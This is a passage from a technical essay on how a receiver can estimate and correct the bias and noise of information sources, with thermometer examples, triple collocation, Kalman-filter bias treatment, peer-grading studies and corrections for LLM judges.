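Not every small doubt has this effect. The receivers will come to agree if their doubts about the frequencies fall off as quickly as a normal distribution. They may not if extreme frequencies remain more plausible, as under a power law, though even then their beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate. The example also depends on a receiver that treats 72% as nearly conclusive and 70% as meaningless. If a higher share of "hot" reports can never count against a hot room, lasting disagreement is still possible but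 no longer close to certain. Acemoglu and colleagues use an example from weapons inspection to defend the case where a higher share can count against it. Radioactive residue at three sites suggests a secret nuclear programme, but residue everywhere in the country suggests a faulty detector.

### The receiver's own observations

Collecting more reports from a source won't reveal its bias, so the receiver needs a reference to compare them with. The most accessible reference is the receiver's own view of the world but, as with the mismatch m earlier, the comparison reveals only the difference between the source's bias and the receiver's. If the receiver's thermometer reads one degree high without the receiver knowing, the receiver will estimate A's bias as 2 degrees instead of 3, and its corrected temperatures will be one degree too high.

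Noise in the receiver's thermometer matters much less. Even if that noise had a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a thousand comparisons would give the average gap to within about 0.16 degrees. A noisy thermometer can therefore calibrate a more precise one, provided its own errors average to zero.

A constant error in the reference passes into the estimate at its original size, but other errors can grow. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows this with a model of news audiences. Receivers in the model follow a long series of issues, such as how well masks work or how much fraud occurred in an election, and never learn the truth about any of them. A source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth, and its bias is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position on each issue, which in the model is unrelated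 to the truth. Receivers also reason about each issue themselves. Their reasoning has its own accuracy and bias, but they assume the bias is zero.

The receiver judges a source by how well its reports correlate with the receiver's own conclusions. In the long run, its estimate of the source's accuracy, which Gentzkow and colleagues call trust, is

trust = source's accuracy + (receiver's bias × source's bias) / receiver's accuracy

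Suppose the receiver's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. The receiver assigns a trust of 0.6 to a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6, which is correct. It assigns a trust of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 to a source with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 in the same direction as its own, so it prefers the less accurate source. If that source had the opposite bias, the receiver would assign it a trust of only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

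A small bias has a large effect because the receiver divides its correlation with a source by its own accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.2, the receiver expects its conclusions to correlate at only 0.2 with those of a perfect source. The like-minded source reaches 0.14, partly through the shared leaning, and so appears 70% as accurate as a perfect source. When the receiver's bias is nearly as large as its accuracy, a source that always reports the partisan position and carries no information about the truth gets a trust close to 1.

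Neither consulting a wider range of sources nor admitting to a small bias of fixed size reliably solves this problem. A receiver that is unsure of its own accuracy can even become overconfident, because a higher estimate of its own accuracy helps explain why its conclusions match a biased source so well. But giving up the reference would be worse. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that a receiver with no view it trusts in advance can't rule out any accuracy between −1 and 1 for any source.

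### Later outcomes

Sometimes the receiver learns the truth after the report, for instance when somebody brings a reliable thermometer into the room. Each outcome reveals one error, y − x. The average of n errors estimates b with a standard error of σ/√n, so nine outcomes give A's three-degree bias to within about a third of a degree. When the reports are categories, outcomes break the label symmetry, as the tally of checked reports did for the two-state liar. No other reference reveals as much about a single sender with as few assumptions.

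However, the outcomes may come from an unrepresentative set of claims. If A reads three degrees high in occupied rooms and correctly in empty ones, and the receiver learns the truth only about occupied rooms, it will wrongly subtract three degrees from A's readings in empty rooms. The receiver can avoid this if it can choose which claims to check.

The receiver's reaction can also change the outcome. Suppose A correctly reports 23 degrees, the receiver opens a window, and an hour later somebody measures 20 degrees. A's report now looks three degrees too high.

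The record of the outcome may itself contain errors. If the receiver knows how often the record is wrong, it can allow for this with the method that gave Liu and Chen's paper its title. Suppose a record of whether rooms were hot or cold is right 80% of the time for both kinds of room. An honest sender that is right 70% of the time will match it in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases, which understates its accuracy. A surrogate score corrects for this by awarding 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for a match and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 for a mismatch. The sender's average score is then

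0.62 × 1.33 − 0.38 × 0.33 = 0.70

A lying sender that is right 10% of the time will match the record in 26% of cases, and its corrected scores will average 0.10. The correction assumes that the sender and the record make their errors independently. It also needs more data as the record's error rate approaches one half, because the scores become more variable. If the receiver doesn't know the record's error rates, the record is another source with an unknown bias.

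### Known base rates

A receiver that never learns any individual true value may still know the average of the true values, and can use it to estimate a source's bias. Suppose the rooms that A reports on have an average temperature of 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 between rooms. A's reports will average 23, so the receiver can estimate A's bias as 3 degrees. After 100 rooms, the standard error of this estimate is √(4 + 1)/10, or about 0.22 degrees. Gentzkow and colleagues can likewise leave constant offsets out of their model, because their receivers know the average of the truth and would eventually learn each source's offset from the average of its reports.

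Any error in the base rate becomes an error in the estimated bias. If a warm spell raises the rooms' average to 22, A's reports will average 25, and a receiver that still expects 20 will estimate A's bias as 5 instead of 3.

A sender can also easily match a base rate while lying. If rooms average 20, a sender that reports 40 − x describes every warm room as cool and every cool room as warm, but its reports have the correct average and spread. With categories, the share of "hot" reports is correct whenever the sender calls as many hot rooms cold as cold rooms hot. Suppose 30 rooms in 100 are hot. A sender could report all 30 as cold and 30 of the 70 cold rooms as hot. It would say "hot" 30 times in 100, as an honest sender would, but all 30 of those reports would be false.

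Knowing how often it is actually hot therefore lets a receiver detect a sender that says "hot" too often, but not one whose false "hot" and false "cold" reports balance out. The known frequency is more useful when there are several independent senders, because it can supply the one bit of information needed to rule out the mirror world, in which hot and cold are swapped.

### Comparing three sources

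A single extra sender doesn't help much as a reference. As the case of A and B showed, a receiver can't tell from the gap between two senders how much of the bias or the noise comes from each.

A third sender solves the problem for noise. The method is called triple collocation, and Ad Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 to compare ocean winds from buoys, satellite radar and a weather model, since no instrument could serve as the truth. Let sender C have a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so that its noise variance is 2.25. The true temperature cancels out of every gap between two senders, and if their errors are independent, the variances of the gaps are

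A and B: σ_A² + σ_B² = 5

A and C: σ_A² + σ_C² = 3.25

B and C: σ_B² + σ_C² = 6.25

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives 2σ_A² = 2, so A's noise variance is 1. The same method gives 4 for B and 2.25 for C. In *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012) obtain A's variance in an equivalent way, by averaging the product (y_A − y_B)(y_A − y_C). The receiver has to remove the constant offsets between the senders before averaging. Otherwise the product of the average gaps, 3 × 2 = 6, would be added to the result, and A's variance would appear to be 7.

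The receiver can't find the biases in the same way. The average gaps are 3 degrees between A and B, 2 between A and C, and −1 between B and C. But the last is just the difference of the other two, so there are only two independent equations for three biases. A fourth sender would add one independent equation and one more unknown. The usual approach is to choose one source as the standard and set its bias to zero. If the receiver chooses B, it finds that A reads three degrees high and C one degree high. If it chooses A, it finds that B reads three degrees low and C two degrees low. Both sets of biases fit the data equally well.

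Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, list an unbiased standard among the method's five assumptions. In their work on wind, the standard is the buoys, which somebody must have calibrated by other means. The method also assumes that the sources' errors are uncorrelated. If B and C had a positive error covariance of 1.5, the equations would return noise variances of 2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.75 for C. These estimates would be too low for B and C, whose errors are correlated, and too high for A.

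### When the sources share a bias

B and C are within one degree of each other, and A is two or three degrees above them. The agreement between B and C doesn't prove that A is biased. If the room is really at 23 and B and C both rely on the same faulty gauge, A is right. Comparing senders also can't reveal an error that they all share, because adding the same amount to every sender's bias leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

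Zwieback and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of five sensors, one in which all five are perfect and another in which all five are noisy but make exactly the same errors. The sensors within each set agree completely, so nothing in the readings distinguishes the two sets. More generally, M sensors have M(M + 1)/2 error variances and covariances, but comparisons can determine only M(M − 1)/2 combinations of these, which is always M too few.

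The method for categories has the same weakness. Suppose the receiver hears three copies of the sender that says "hot" on 80% of hot days and 10% of cold days. Because the copies always agree, any one of them, any two together and all three together say "hot" on the same 31% of days. Given that cold days are more common, the only solution to the three equations is that 31% of days are hot and the senders are never wrong.

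Language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and AI agents, give a practical reason to worry about shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public collections of multiple-choice tests. In the collection with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the collection with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, which the random baseline ignores. But a receiver that relies on agreement as evidence could be misled whatever the cause.

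Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the best models or using different companies therefore doesn't make their errors independent. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. A grader accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake, so it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and model against known answers.

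*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting often failed to pick the correct answer. A receiver could instead try to weight the models by error rates learned from their agreement, but Liu and Chen's method for doing so requires independence, which these models lack.

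Senders can also pick up a shared error from the channel between them. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds, on a unitless scale from 50 to 250. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer but had been told that it might be noisy. From the second round on, they also saw one another's previous estimates. In some groups, the experimenters added a random error of up to 5 points to each estimate, separately for each person who read it. In others, they added the error before storing the estimate, so several people could see the same wrong number.

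Groups with shared errors spent 21.7% of rounds clustered around a wrong value, compared with 10.0% for groups with separate errors. The displayed numbers lined up around a wrong value at least once in 72% of the groups with shared errors and 49% of the others. People gave their peers' estimates about the same weight in both conditions, so greater trust doesn't explain the difference. The conditions differed in the correlation between the errors that different readers saw, which was about 0.64 for shared errors and close to zero for separate ones. Groups that saw unaltered estimates spent 16.2% of rounds clustered around a wrong value. The difference between them and the shared-error groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that shared errors are worse than none.

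The participants also shared a bias. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's estimates, their answers were on average 14 to 18 units too low, depending on the condition. Salahshour and colleagues suggest this was because high readings seemed implausible for a room. A group's average error in that round predicted its members' later errors better than their own first errors did. Other people's estimates could hardly expose a bias that most of the group shared, but the thermometer could have. However, a reference can correct a bias only if the receiver trusts it more than the reports it is meant to check, and participants gave the thermometer little weight once they had their peers' estimates.

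### Choosing a reference

The table assumes that each sender's bias is constant or follows a fixed rule.

| What the receiver has | What it can learn | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| One sender's reports on a fixed quantity | The sender's noise, and the sum of truth and bias | Its prior decides how to divide the sum |
| Its own observations | The sender's bias relative to its own | A bias of its own that it doesn't know about |
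| Later outcomes | Bias and noise, and whether the sender reverses the truth | Unrepresentative outcomes, errors in the record, or outcomes that its own reaction changed |
| A known average or base rate | A constant offset, or a category that the sender reports too often | An outdated base rate, or lies that balance out |
| Two senders | The difference between their biases, and the sum of their noise variances | Nothing shows which sender is at fault |
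| Three or more senders with independent errors | Each sender's noise, and biases relative to a chosen standard | A biased standard, or errors that the senders share |
| Many independent senders reporting one of two states, and knowledge of which state is more common | The senders' average error rates, including whether they mostly lie | Shared errors, or states that are equally common |
| Senders that all have the same bias | Their differences from one another | Agreement that looks like accuracy |

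## Adding a bias term to the receiver's model

A receiver with a reference can learn a sender's bias and subtract it from later reports, keeping most of the information in them. To do this, its generative model needs a bias term b, treated as an unknown with its own prior, alongside the hidden state x and the noise level σ. Without that term, the receiver can only give less weight to reports from a sender that reads high.

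### Learning the bias from checked claims

Suppose the receiver knows from experience that most senders are within a few degrees of the truth, and that they err in both directions equally often. It gives b a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Sender A, which reads three degrees high with σ = 1, then makes some claims that the receiver can check. For each checked claim, the receiver learns the true temperature and computes the error

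y − x = b + ε

This has the form of a noisy report on b, so the receiver can learn b with the rule it already uses for temperatures. If its current estimate of the bias is b̂, with variance v, each new error changes the estimate by

K(y − x − b̂), where K = v / (v + σ²)

and reduces the variance to (1 − K)v. If the first error is 3 degrees, K is 4/5 and the estimate goes from 0 to 2.4. After ten checked claims that are 3 degrees too high on average, the estimate is

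b̂ = (10 × 3) / (10 + 0.25) = 2.93

with a standard deviation of 1/√10.25, or 0.31. The 0.25 is the precision of the prior, which counts for as much as a quarter of a checked claim.

When A next reports on a room that the receiver can't check, the receiver subtracts 2.93. The corrected report has a variance of 1 from A's noise plus 0.098 from the remaining uncertainty about b, so its effective precision is about 0.91. A receiver that expects 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 and hears "23" now estimates 20.06 degrees instead of 22.4.

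| Checked claims, 3 degrees high on average | Estimated bias | Standard deviation | Precision of a corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Before any checks, A's precision is slightly below the 0.25 of sender B, which is unbiased with σ = 2. After one check, A's precision is higher than B's. After ten, a receiver with one report from each sender gives A a weight of 0.78 and expects a root-mean-square error of 0.93 degrees. The lowest error it could achieve by discounting was 1.7 degrees.

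The receiver seldom knows σ in advance, but it can learn σ from the same errors if it subtracts b̂ from them first. The learned variance is then close to 1, instead of the 10 that a receiver without a bias term would learn. After ten claims, σ is still uncertain by about a quarter, which makes b slightly more uncertain. With vague priors on both, ten errors with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 give a 95% interval for b of 3 ± 0.72, compared with 3 ± 0.62 if the receiver knew σ.

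All this assumes that the sender's bias is the same on claims the receiver checks as on claims it doesn't. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018), which learns student graders' biases from "probe" papers, calls this assumption crucial, but not restrictive as long as the graders don't know which papers are the probes.

### The error that later reports share

The remaining uncertainty about b differs from noise because it affects every later report in the same way. If A's bias is really 3.2, every corrected report will be 0.27 degrees too high on average. When the receiver averages m corrected reports on one temperature, the variance of the result is

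σ²/m + v

The first term shrinks as reports accumulate, but the second stays at 0.098. A hundred reports give a standard deviation of 0.33, and more reports can't bring it below 0.31. A receiver that gave each corrected report a precision of 0.91 and treated their errors as independent would calculate 0.10 for those hundred reports. Even unlimited reports from A are worth only about eleven reports with independent errors.

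To avoid this mistake, the receiver has to keep a joint belief about x and b, including their covariance, instead of adding v to the noise without tracking where it came from. Only more checks will lower the floor. A hundred checked claims would bring it to 0.10.

The floor also applies to the average temperature of a hundred different rooms, since A's bias is the same in each. It doesn't apply to comparisons between rooms, because b cancels when the receiver subtracts one of A's reports from another. The receiver can therefore use A to tell which of two rooms is warmer, even if it has never checked A.

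### Friedland's separate-bias filter

Engineers met this problem in navigation, where a gyroscope or radar may have a steady error of unknown size. Their standard tool is the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing state by predicting each measurement and adjusting its estimate in proportion to the prediction error. The temperature update above is its simplest case. The obvious way to handle a bias is to add it to the quantities the filter tracks. Friedland (1969), in *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering*, showed how to get the same answer with two smaller filters.

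The first filter estimates the state as if there were no bias. The second estimates the bias from the residuals that the first one leaves. The final estimate is

x̂ = x̃ + V b̂

where x̃ is the bias-free estimate and V is the covariance of the state and the bias divided by the variance of the bias. In the room, a report of 23 takes the bias-free estimate from 20 to 22.4. Each degree of bias raises that estimate by 0.8 degrees, so V is −0.8. With the bias estimate of 2.93 from the ten checks, the result is 22.4 − 0.8 × 2.93 = 20.06, as before.

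Because x̃ and V don't depend on b̂, the receiver can correct for a bias it discovers late without going back to the original reports. For example, if it first assumed A was unbiased and stored the estimate of 22.4 along with V, it can correct that estimate after checking A's claims.

The second filter needs residuals that depend on b, and A's reports alone don't provide them. *On the Calibration Problem* (Friedland, 1977) gives the general condition for constant unknowns. When there are more unknowns than components in each observation, a filter can determine the unknowns only if the way they combine changes over time. Every report from A contains the same combination, x + b.

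A receiver can detect a bias by getting a second reading that combines the bias and the true value differently, as carpenters do with a spirit level. The first reading is the tilt of the shelf plus the error of the level. When the carpenter turns the level end for end, the tilt changes sign but the error doesn't, so half the sum of the two readings is the error. A receiver could do the same by asking A how warm the room is and then how far it is below 30 degrees. If A adds three to every number it states, it will answer 23 and 13 for a room at 20. These add up to 36 instead of 30, which reveals the bias. But if A believes that the room is at 23, or wants the receiver to believe it, it will answer 23 and 7, which add up to 30 and don't reveal the bias.

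When the data can't determine the bias, Friedland (1976), in *Recursive Filtering in the Presence of Biases with Irreducible Uncertainty*, simplified his filter by assuming that the bias variance never shrinks. Schmidt's related "consider filter" accounts for the variance of the bias but never updates its estimate of the bias. Zanetti and Bishop, in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases*, show that this filter is mathematically equivalent to treating the bias as another source of error, with the correct correlations over time. If A's bias has a prior standard deviation of 2 and the receiver has no reference, a receiver using this filter responds to a report of 23 by moving its estimate from 20 to 21.3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A receiver that assumed b = 0 would move its estimate to 22.4 and believe its standard deviation was 0.9.

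### Biases that change

A constant offset has the advantage that it needs only one number, which a few checks can determine. It fails for a sender whose error grows or shrinks with the quantity it reports. Suppose a sender understates every departure from 20 degrees by a fifth, so that it reports 16 for a room at 15 and 24 for a room at 25. Its average error is zero, and a constant bias term would find nothing to correct. The receiver needs a scale error s as well:

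y = x + b + s(x − 20) + ε

Here s = −0.2. The receiver can learn s only from checks at different temperatures, and it needs more checks. If σ = 1 and room temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, ten checks give an estimate of s with a standard error of about 0.16, too large to distinguish −0.2 from zero. To undo the compression, the receiver divides each departure from 20 by 0.8, which also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.25.

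A sender's bias may also drift. The receiver can model this by letting b take a small random step between reports, which adds a fixed amount to v each time. Suppose the steps have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and the receiver checks every report. The uncertainty about b then levels off at 0.31 degrees. Old checks go out of date, so unlimited checks on this sender measure its current bias about as well as ten checks on a sender whose bias is constant. If the checks stop, the uncertainty grows again and reaches about 1 degree after a hundred more reports.

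When the bias is constant, K shrinks towards zero and late errors barely change the estimate, but when the bias drifts, K levels off, in this example at about 0.1, so the estimate keeps following the sender. Friedland (1978), in *Notes on Separate-Bias Estimation*, showed that a filter whose bias variance never decreases settles into fixed gains of this kind, without a lasting error in either the state or the bias.

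In other cases the bias depends on the kind of claim. Language models that judge which of two answers is better may favour the longer answer, the one in a particular position or the one from their own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each such preference as a miscalibration on an identifiable group of cases and corrects the judge's stated probabilities afterwards to limit the error on all the groups at once. In tests on pairs of answers, this reduced the error both on groups specified to the method and on groups that weren't, and it improved the judge's predictions. A receiver that learned a separate offset for every group would need enough checked claims in each, so it helps if claims checked in one group can also inform the corrections for others.

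### Error rates for each state

When reports are categories, the free likelihood matrix described earlier replaces b. Statisticians call it a confusion matrix. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene used one for each doctor to combine their conflicting records of the same patients. Their method alternates between inferring the true states from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices from the inferred states.

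With two states, the matrix has two free entries: sensitivity, the probability that the source accepts a true claim, and specificity, the probability that it rejects a false one. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, show why a single accuracy figure can't replace them. In their example, three actors belong in a film's cast list and a fourth does not. One website lists a single correct actor. Another lists two correct actors and the wrong one. Each site is right about two of the four names, so both have an accuracy of one half. But the first site has a specificity of 1, so a name on its list is almost certainly right. The second has a specificity of 0. It lists two of the three true cast members and the only false one, so on these few entries, its listing is weak evidence against a name.

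Zhao and colleagues' Latent Truth Model learns both rates for every source without any checked answers. On book authors listed by 879 online sellers, it was correct on 99.5% of the entries that the researchers had verified by hand, compared with 88.0% for majority voting. On film directors from 12 sources, it scored 89.2%, compared with 82.1% for majority voting and 85.2% for the best method with a single accuracy per source.

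The model gets its reference from the prior. For the books, Zhao and colleagues started every source with the equivalent of 1,000 correct rejections and 10 false claims. They warn that without such a strong prior, the model could reverse every truth and still fit the data well, which is the mirror-world problem described earlier. In simulations, accuracy stayed near 100% until the sources' specificity or sensitivity fell below about 0.6, and it approached chance when specificity was around 0.3. A mostly false source can also make the honest ones look better than they are, because they get credit for omitting its false claims. Zhao and colleagues suggest removing such sources and running the model again.

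Checked answers make the assumption about honest sources unnecessary. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true share of correct answers is θ, it will accept on average a share

p = 0.6θ + 0.3

It therefore overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. When 20% of the answers are correct, it accepts 42%, and when 90% are correct, it accepts 84%. Its two error rates are the same in both cases. To undo the error, the receiver solves the equation for θ:

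θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A simpler correction would subtract the judge's average error on the checked answers. If half of those answers were correct, the judge would have accepted 60% of them, so the receiver would subtract 10 points. For the model that is right 90% of the time, this would move the estimate from 84% to 74%, further from the truth. Lee and colleagues show more generally that corrections based on average error, or on how often an accepted answer is correct, fail when the mix of true and false cases changes. The probability of each report given the state can stay the same when the mix changes, and an active-inference agent already stores its likelihood in that form.

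The corrected estimate still has an error floor, set by the number of checked answers. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of an unlimited number of answers, and the receiver has estimated the judge's error rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The corrected estimate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points that comes entirely from the checked answers. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 judged and 200 checked answers, nominal 95% intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

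A receiver that wants only an overall rate may not need the sender, since it could estimate the rate directly from its own checks. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is one half, the corrected judge's estimate is more precise than the direct one only when both exceed about 0.85. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, and none met the condition for that benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition for an easier benchmark.

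### What peer grading has shown

Peer grading in large online courses has provided some of the best-documented tests of the bias term, because students differ in strictness as well as in care. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) analysed 63,199 grades from two runs of a Stanford course on the design of computer interfaces. Their model treats each grade as normally distributed around the true score plus the grader's bias, with a separate precision for each grader. Biases have a zero-mean normal prior, and precisions have a gamma prior, which keeps them positive. This is the report equation with many senders and no checked claims. The graders serve as references for one another, since each submission has several graders and each grader marks several submissions.

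The researchers tested the models on a few submissions, each graded by about 160 students. They repeatedly drew four of a submission's grades and estimated its score from them. Taking the median of the four, as the course did, gave a root-mean-square error of 7.95 percentage points in the first run and 6.43 in the second. Adding only a bias for each grader cut this to 5.42 and 4.84. The most elaborate model, which ties a grader's precision to that student's own marks, reached 5.30 and 4.73, so the bias term supplied about 95% of the improvement. Learning a separate precision for each grader hardly helped, and simulations suggested that learning it would require more than ten grades from each.

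Graders' biases were only partly stable, with a correlation of 0.33 between a grader's estimated biases on consecutive assignments. A version of the model that let bias drift did slightly better in the second run and no better in the first. Piech and colleagues took the average student grade as the truth, so their figures exclude any leniency the students shared.

Staff grades can reveal such shared errors. Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, had teaching assistants mark every submission in a Hamburg course with 219 students. No method they tried improved satisfactorily on the plain average of about six peer grades. In the simplest correction, they averaged each student's errors against the assistants' grades on some submissions and subtracted the result from the student's grades on the others. The same kind of model had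 worked well on artificial data, where four grades with bias correction were as good as nine without it. In the real course, some wrong solutions got zero from the assistants but high marks from most of the students, who had overlooked the same mistake. A fixed offset for each grader can't correct these errors because they depend on the submission.

Later studies mostly favour the bias term, but not in every class. Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, fitted models to four runs of a course with about 120 students each and couldn't predict held-out grades well without bias terms. Their model also allows for students who report something close to the class average without doing the work. Such grades cluster tightly, so a model that treated them as sincere could rate those graders as highly reliable.

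Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, examined two further courses. In a biology class, adding a bias and a precision for each grader improved the total log probability of held-out grades by 531 nats. In an economics class, adding biases alone did not improve it, but then adding precisions improved it by 558 nats, or about half a nat per grade. The economics result is the reverse of what Piech and colleagues found. The economics students were about equally strict but differed in how erratically they graded.

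In the biology class, the more generous student graders were also more consistent, with a correlation of −0.74 between a grader's bias and the logarithm of the grader's variance. This may be partly because the scale ended at 7 and the average grade was 5.4, which left generous graders less room to vary. Weighting the graders by consistency without subtracting their biases would have pushed the grades up.

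### When the extra term is worth having

The receiver can decide whether to include a bias term by comparing how well models with and without it predict the checked claims. For normal errors, the average log probability of a claim depends only on the variance that the model ends up with. Without a bias term, that variance is b² + σ², and with one it is σ². The bias term therefore improves the fit, per checked claim, by

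½ ln((b² + σ²)/σ²) = ½ ln(1 + b²/σ²)

The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation, sets the penalty for each additional unknown at half the natural logarithm of the number of claims. For sender A's ten claims, the penalty for the bias term is ½ ln 10, or about 1.15 nats. The gain is 11.5 nats, so the evidence favours the bias term by more than 10 nats, or odds of about 30,000 to one.

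The receiver needs more checked claims to justify correcting a smaller bias. If A read only 0.3 degrees high, the correction would gain 0.043 nats per claim, and the receiver would need about 44 checked claims to justify it. Correcting the scale error of −0.2 in the earlier example would require about 20. With fewer claims, the simpler model should predict about as well.

An active-inference agent makes the same trade-off when it minimises free energy, which is complexity minus accuracy. Moving the belief about b from 0 ± 2 to 2.93 ± 0.31 adds 2.4 nats of complexity, which is small compared with the gain in fit. If the prior is already wide, making it ten times wider adds another 2.3 nats, because the prior then spreads its probability over biases that no sender has. A receiver with a very vague prior may therefore reject a bias term that a sensible prior would have justified.

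The comparison works only on data that depend on the bias. If the receiver has only A's reports on one temperature, a model with a bias term predicts those reports no better than a model without one, so the receiver can't conclude from their equal performance that A is unbiased.

### The prior on the bias

Without a reference, the receiver has only its prior to separate truth from bias in A's reports, as in the earlier example where it expects 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. The table extends that example to narrower and wider priors. In the middle column, the receiver has heard infinitely many reports from A that average 23 and has checked none. In the last column, it has instead checked ten claims.

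| Prior standard deviation of b | Estimated temperature, no checks | Estimated bias, ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.99 ± 0.10 | 0.27 ± 0.10 |
| 1 | 22.4 ± 0.9 | 2.73 ± 0.30 |
| 2 | 21.5 ± 1.4 | 2.93 ± 0.31 |
| 20 | 20.03 ± 1.99 | 3.00 ± 0.32 |

With a narrow prior on the bias and no checks, the receiver is almost certain of a temperature three degrees too high. With a vague prior, it attributes nearly all of the extra three degrees to bias and learns nothing about the room. Its estimate is right if the room is at 20, but if the room were at 23 and A were honest, the receiver would reach the same estimate and wrongly attribute the difference to bias. A receiver with a vague prior on the bias can therefore keep its earlier belief no matter how many reports contradict it.

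Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied this failure in scientific computing, where researchers adjust a simulation's parameters until its output matches observations. Every simulation differs somewhat from reality, and this difference, called model discrepancy, corresponds to b. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the failure with a machine that turns effort into work. In theory, work equals effort times an efficiency of 0.65, but friction reduces the output as effort increases. Fitting the theory without a discrepancy term gives an efficiency of 0.562 ± 0.029 from 11 observations and 0.571 ± 0.012 from 91. The extra data shrink the uncertainty but reduce the error only slightly, so the estimate goes from about three standard deviations below the true value to more than six.

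A flexible discrepancy term is a curve that can take almost any smooth shape and has a prior mean of zero. Adding one makes the range of plausible efficiencies much wider, which corrects the overconfidence, but the range still misses 0.65. For any efficiency, some curve makes up the difference between theory and reality, so no number of observations can separate the efficiency from the discrepancy. The model predicts the machine's output accurately for levels of effort that the data cover, but not for levels far beyond them. Likewise, a receiver with a flexible bias term can forecast A's next report accurately and still be wrong about the room.

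The analysis recovers the true efficiency only when the prior on the discrepancy is realistic. For the machine, O'Hagan used knowledge of how friction works to require that the discrepancy curve and its slope be zero at zero effort, where friction has no effect, and that the curve be falling at two points further along. A receiver might similarly know that a sender reads correctly in empty rooms, or that it never reads low. In the first case, the receiver could learn the temperature while the room is empty. If the temperature stays the same when people come in, the receiver could then learn the bias from the change in the sender's reports.

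Ten checks remove most of the prior's influence unless the prior was very narrow (see the last column of the table). Zarkoob and colleagues found that in simulated classes, a prior much narrower than the real spread of biases made the bias estimates worse. In their four real classes, the best prior standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 5 was 0.1 in two and 1 in the other two. A receiver that deals with many senders can use the biases it has measured in others to set a reasonable prior width for a sender it has never checked.

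## Modelling what the sender wants

A constant bias term works only if the sender errs in the same direction on every topic. Suppose a seller scores its own product, a rival's product and tomorrow's weather for a receiver. On average it overrates its own product by 3 points, underrates the rival's by 3 and scores the weather correctly, and every score has noise with σ = 1. If the receiver checks equally many claims on each topic, the average error is zero, so the receiver estimates a constant bias of zero. The mean squared error is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 + 1 = 7, so the receiver concludes that the seller is unbiased but noisy, with a precision of 1/7, or about 0.14.

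The receiver then fails to correct the three-point errors about both products, and it treats the weather reports as a seventh as precise as they are. A receiver that had checked only claims about the seller's own product would do worse, because it would learn a bias of 3, subtract 3 from every report, and put the rival's product 6 points too low instead of 3.

### Tying the bias to the sender's stake

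The seller's errors follow its interests, so the receiver can put those interests into the report equation:

y = x + ks + ε

Here s is the sender's stake in the topic. For a seller, s is +1 if it gains from a higher score, −1 if it gains from a lower one and 0 if it doesn't care. The receiver learns the coefficient k, which is the bias per unit of stake. For this seller, k is 3.

To estimate k, the receiver multiplies each checked error by its stake, so the average errors of +3 and −3 both become +3 and no longer cancel. Subtracting ks from the errors leaves a variance of 1, the seller's true noise. Of twelve checked claims, four on each topic, only the eight with a nonzero stake help estimate k. If the prior on k has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is 24/8.25 = 2.91, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

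This model has no more unknowns than the one with a constant bias, but it fits better by ½ ln 7, or 0.97 nats, per checked claim. After twelve claims, the odds in its favour are over 100,000 to one.
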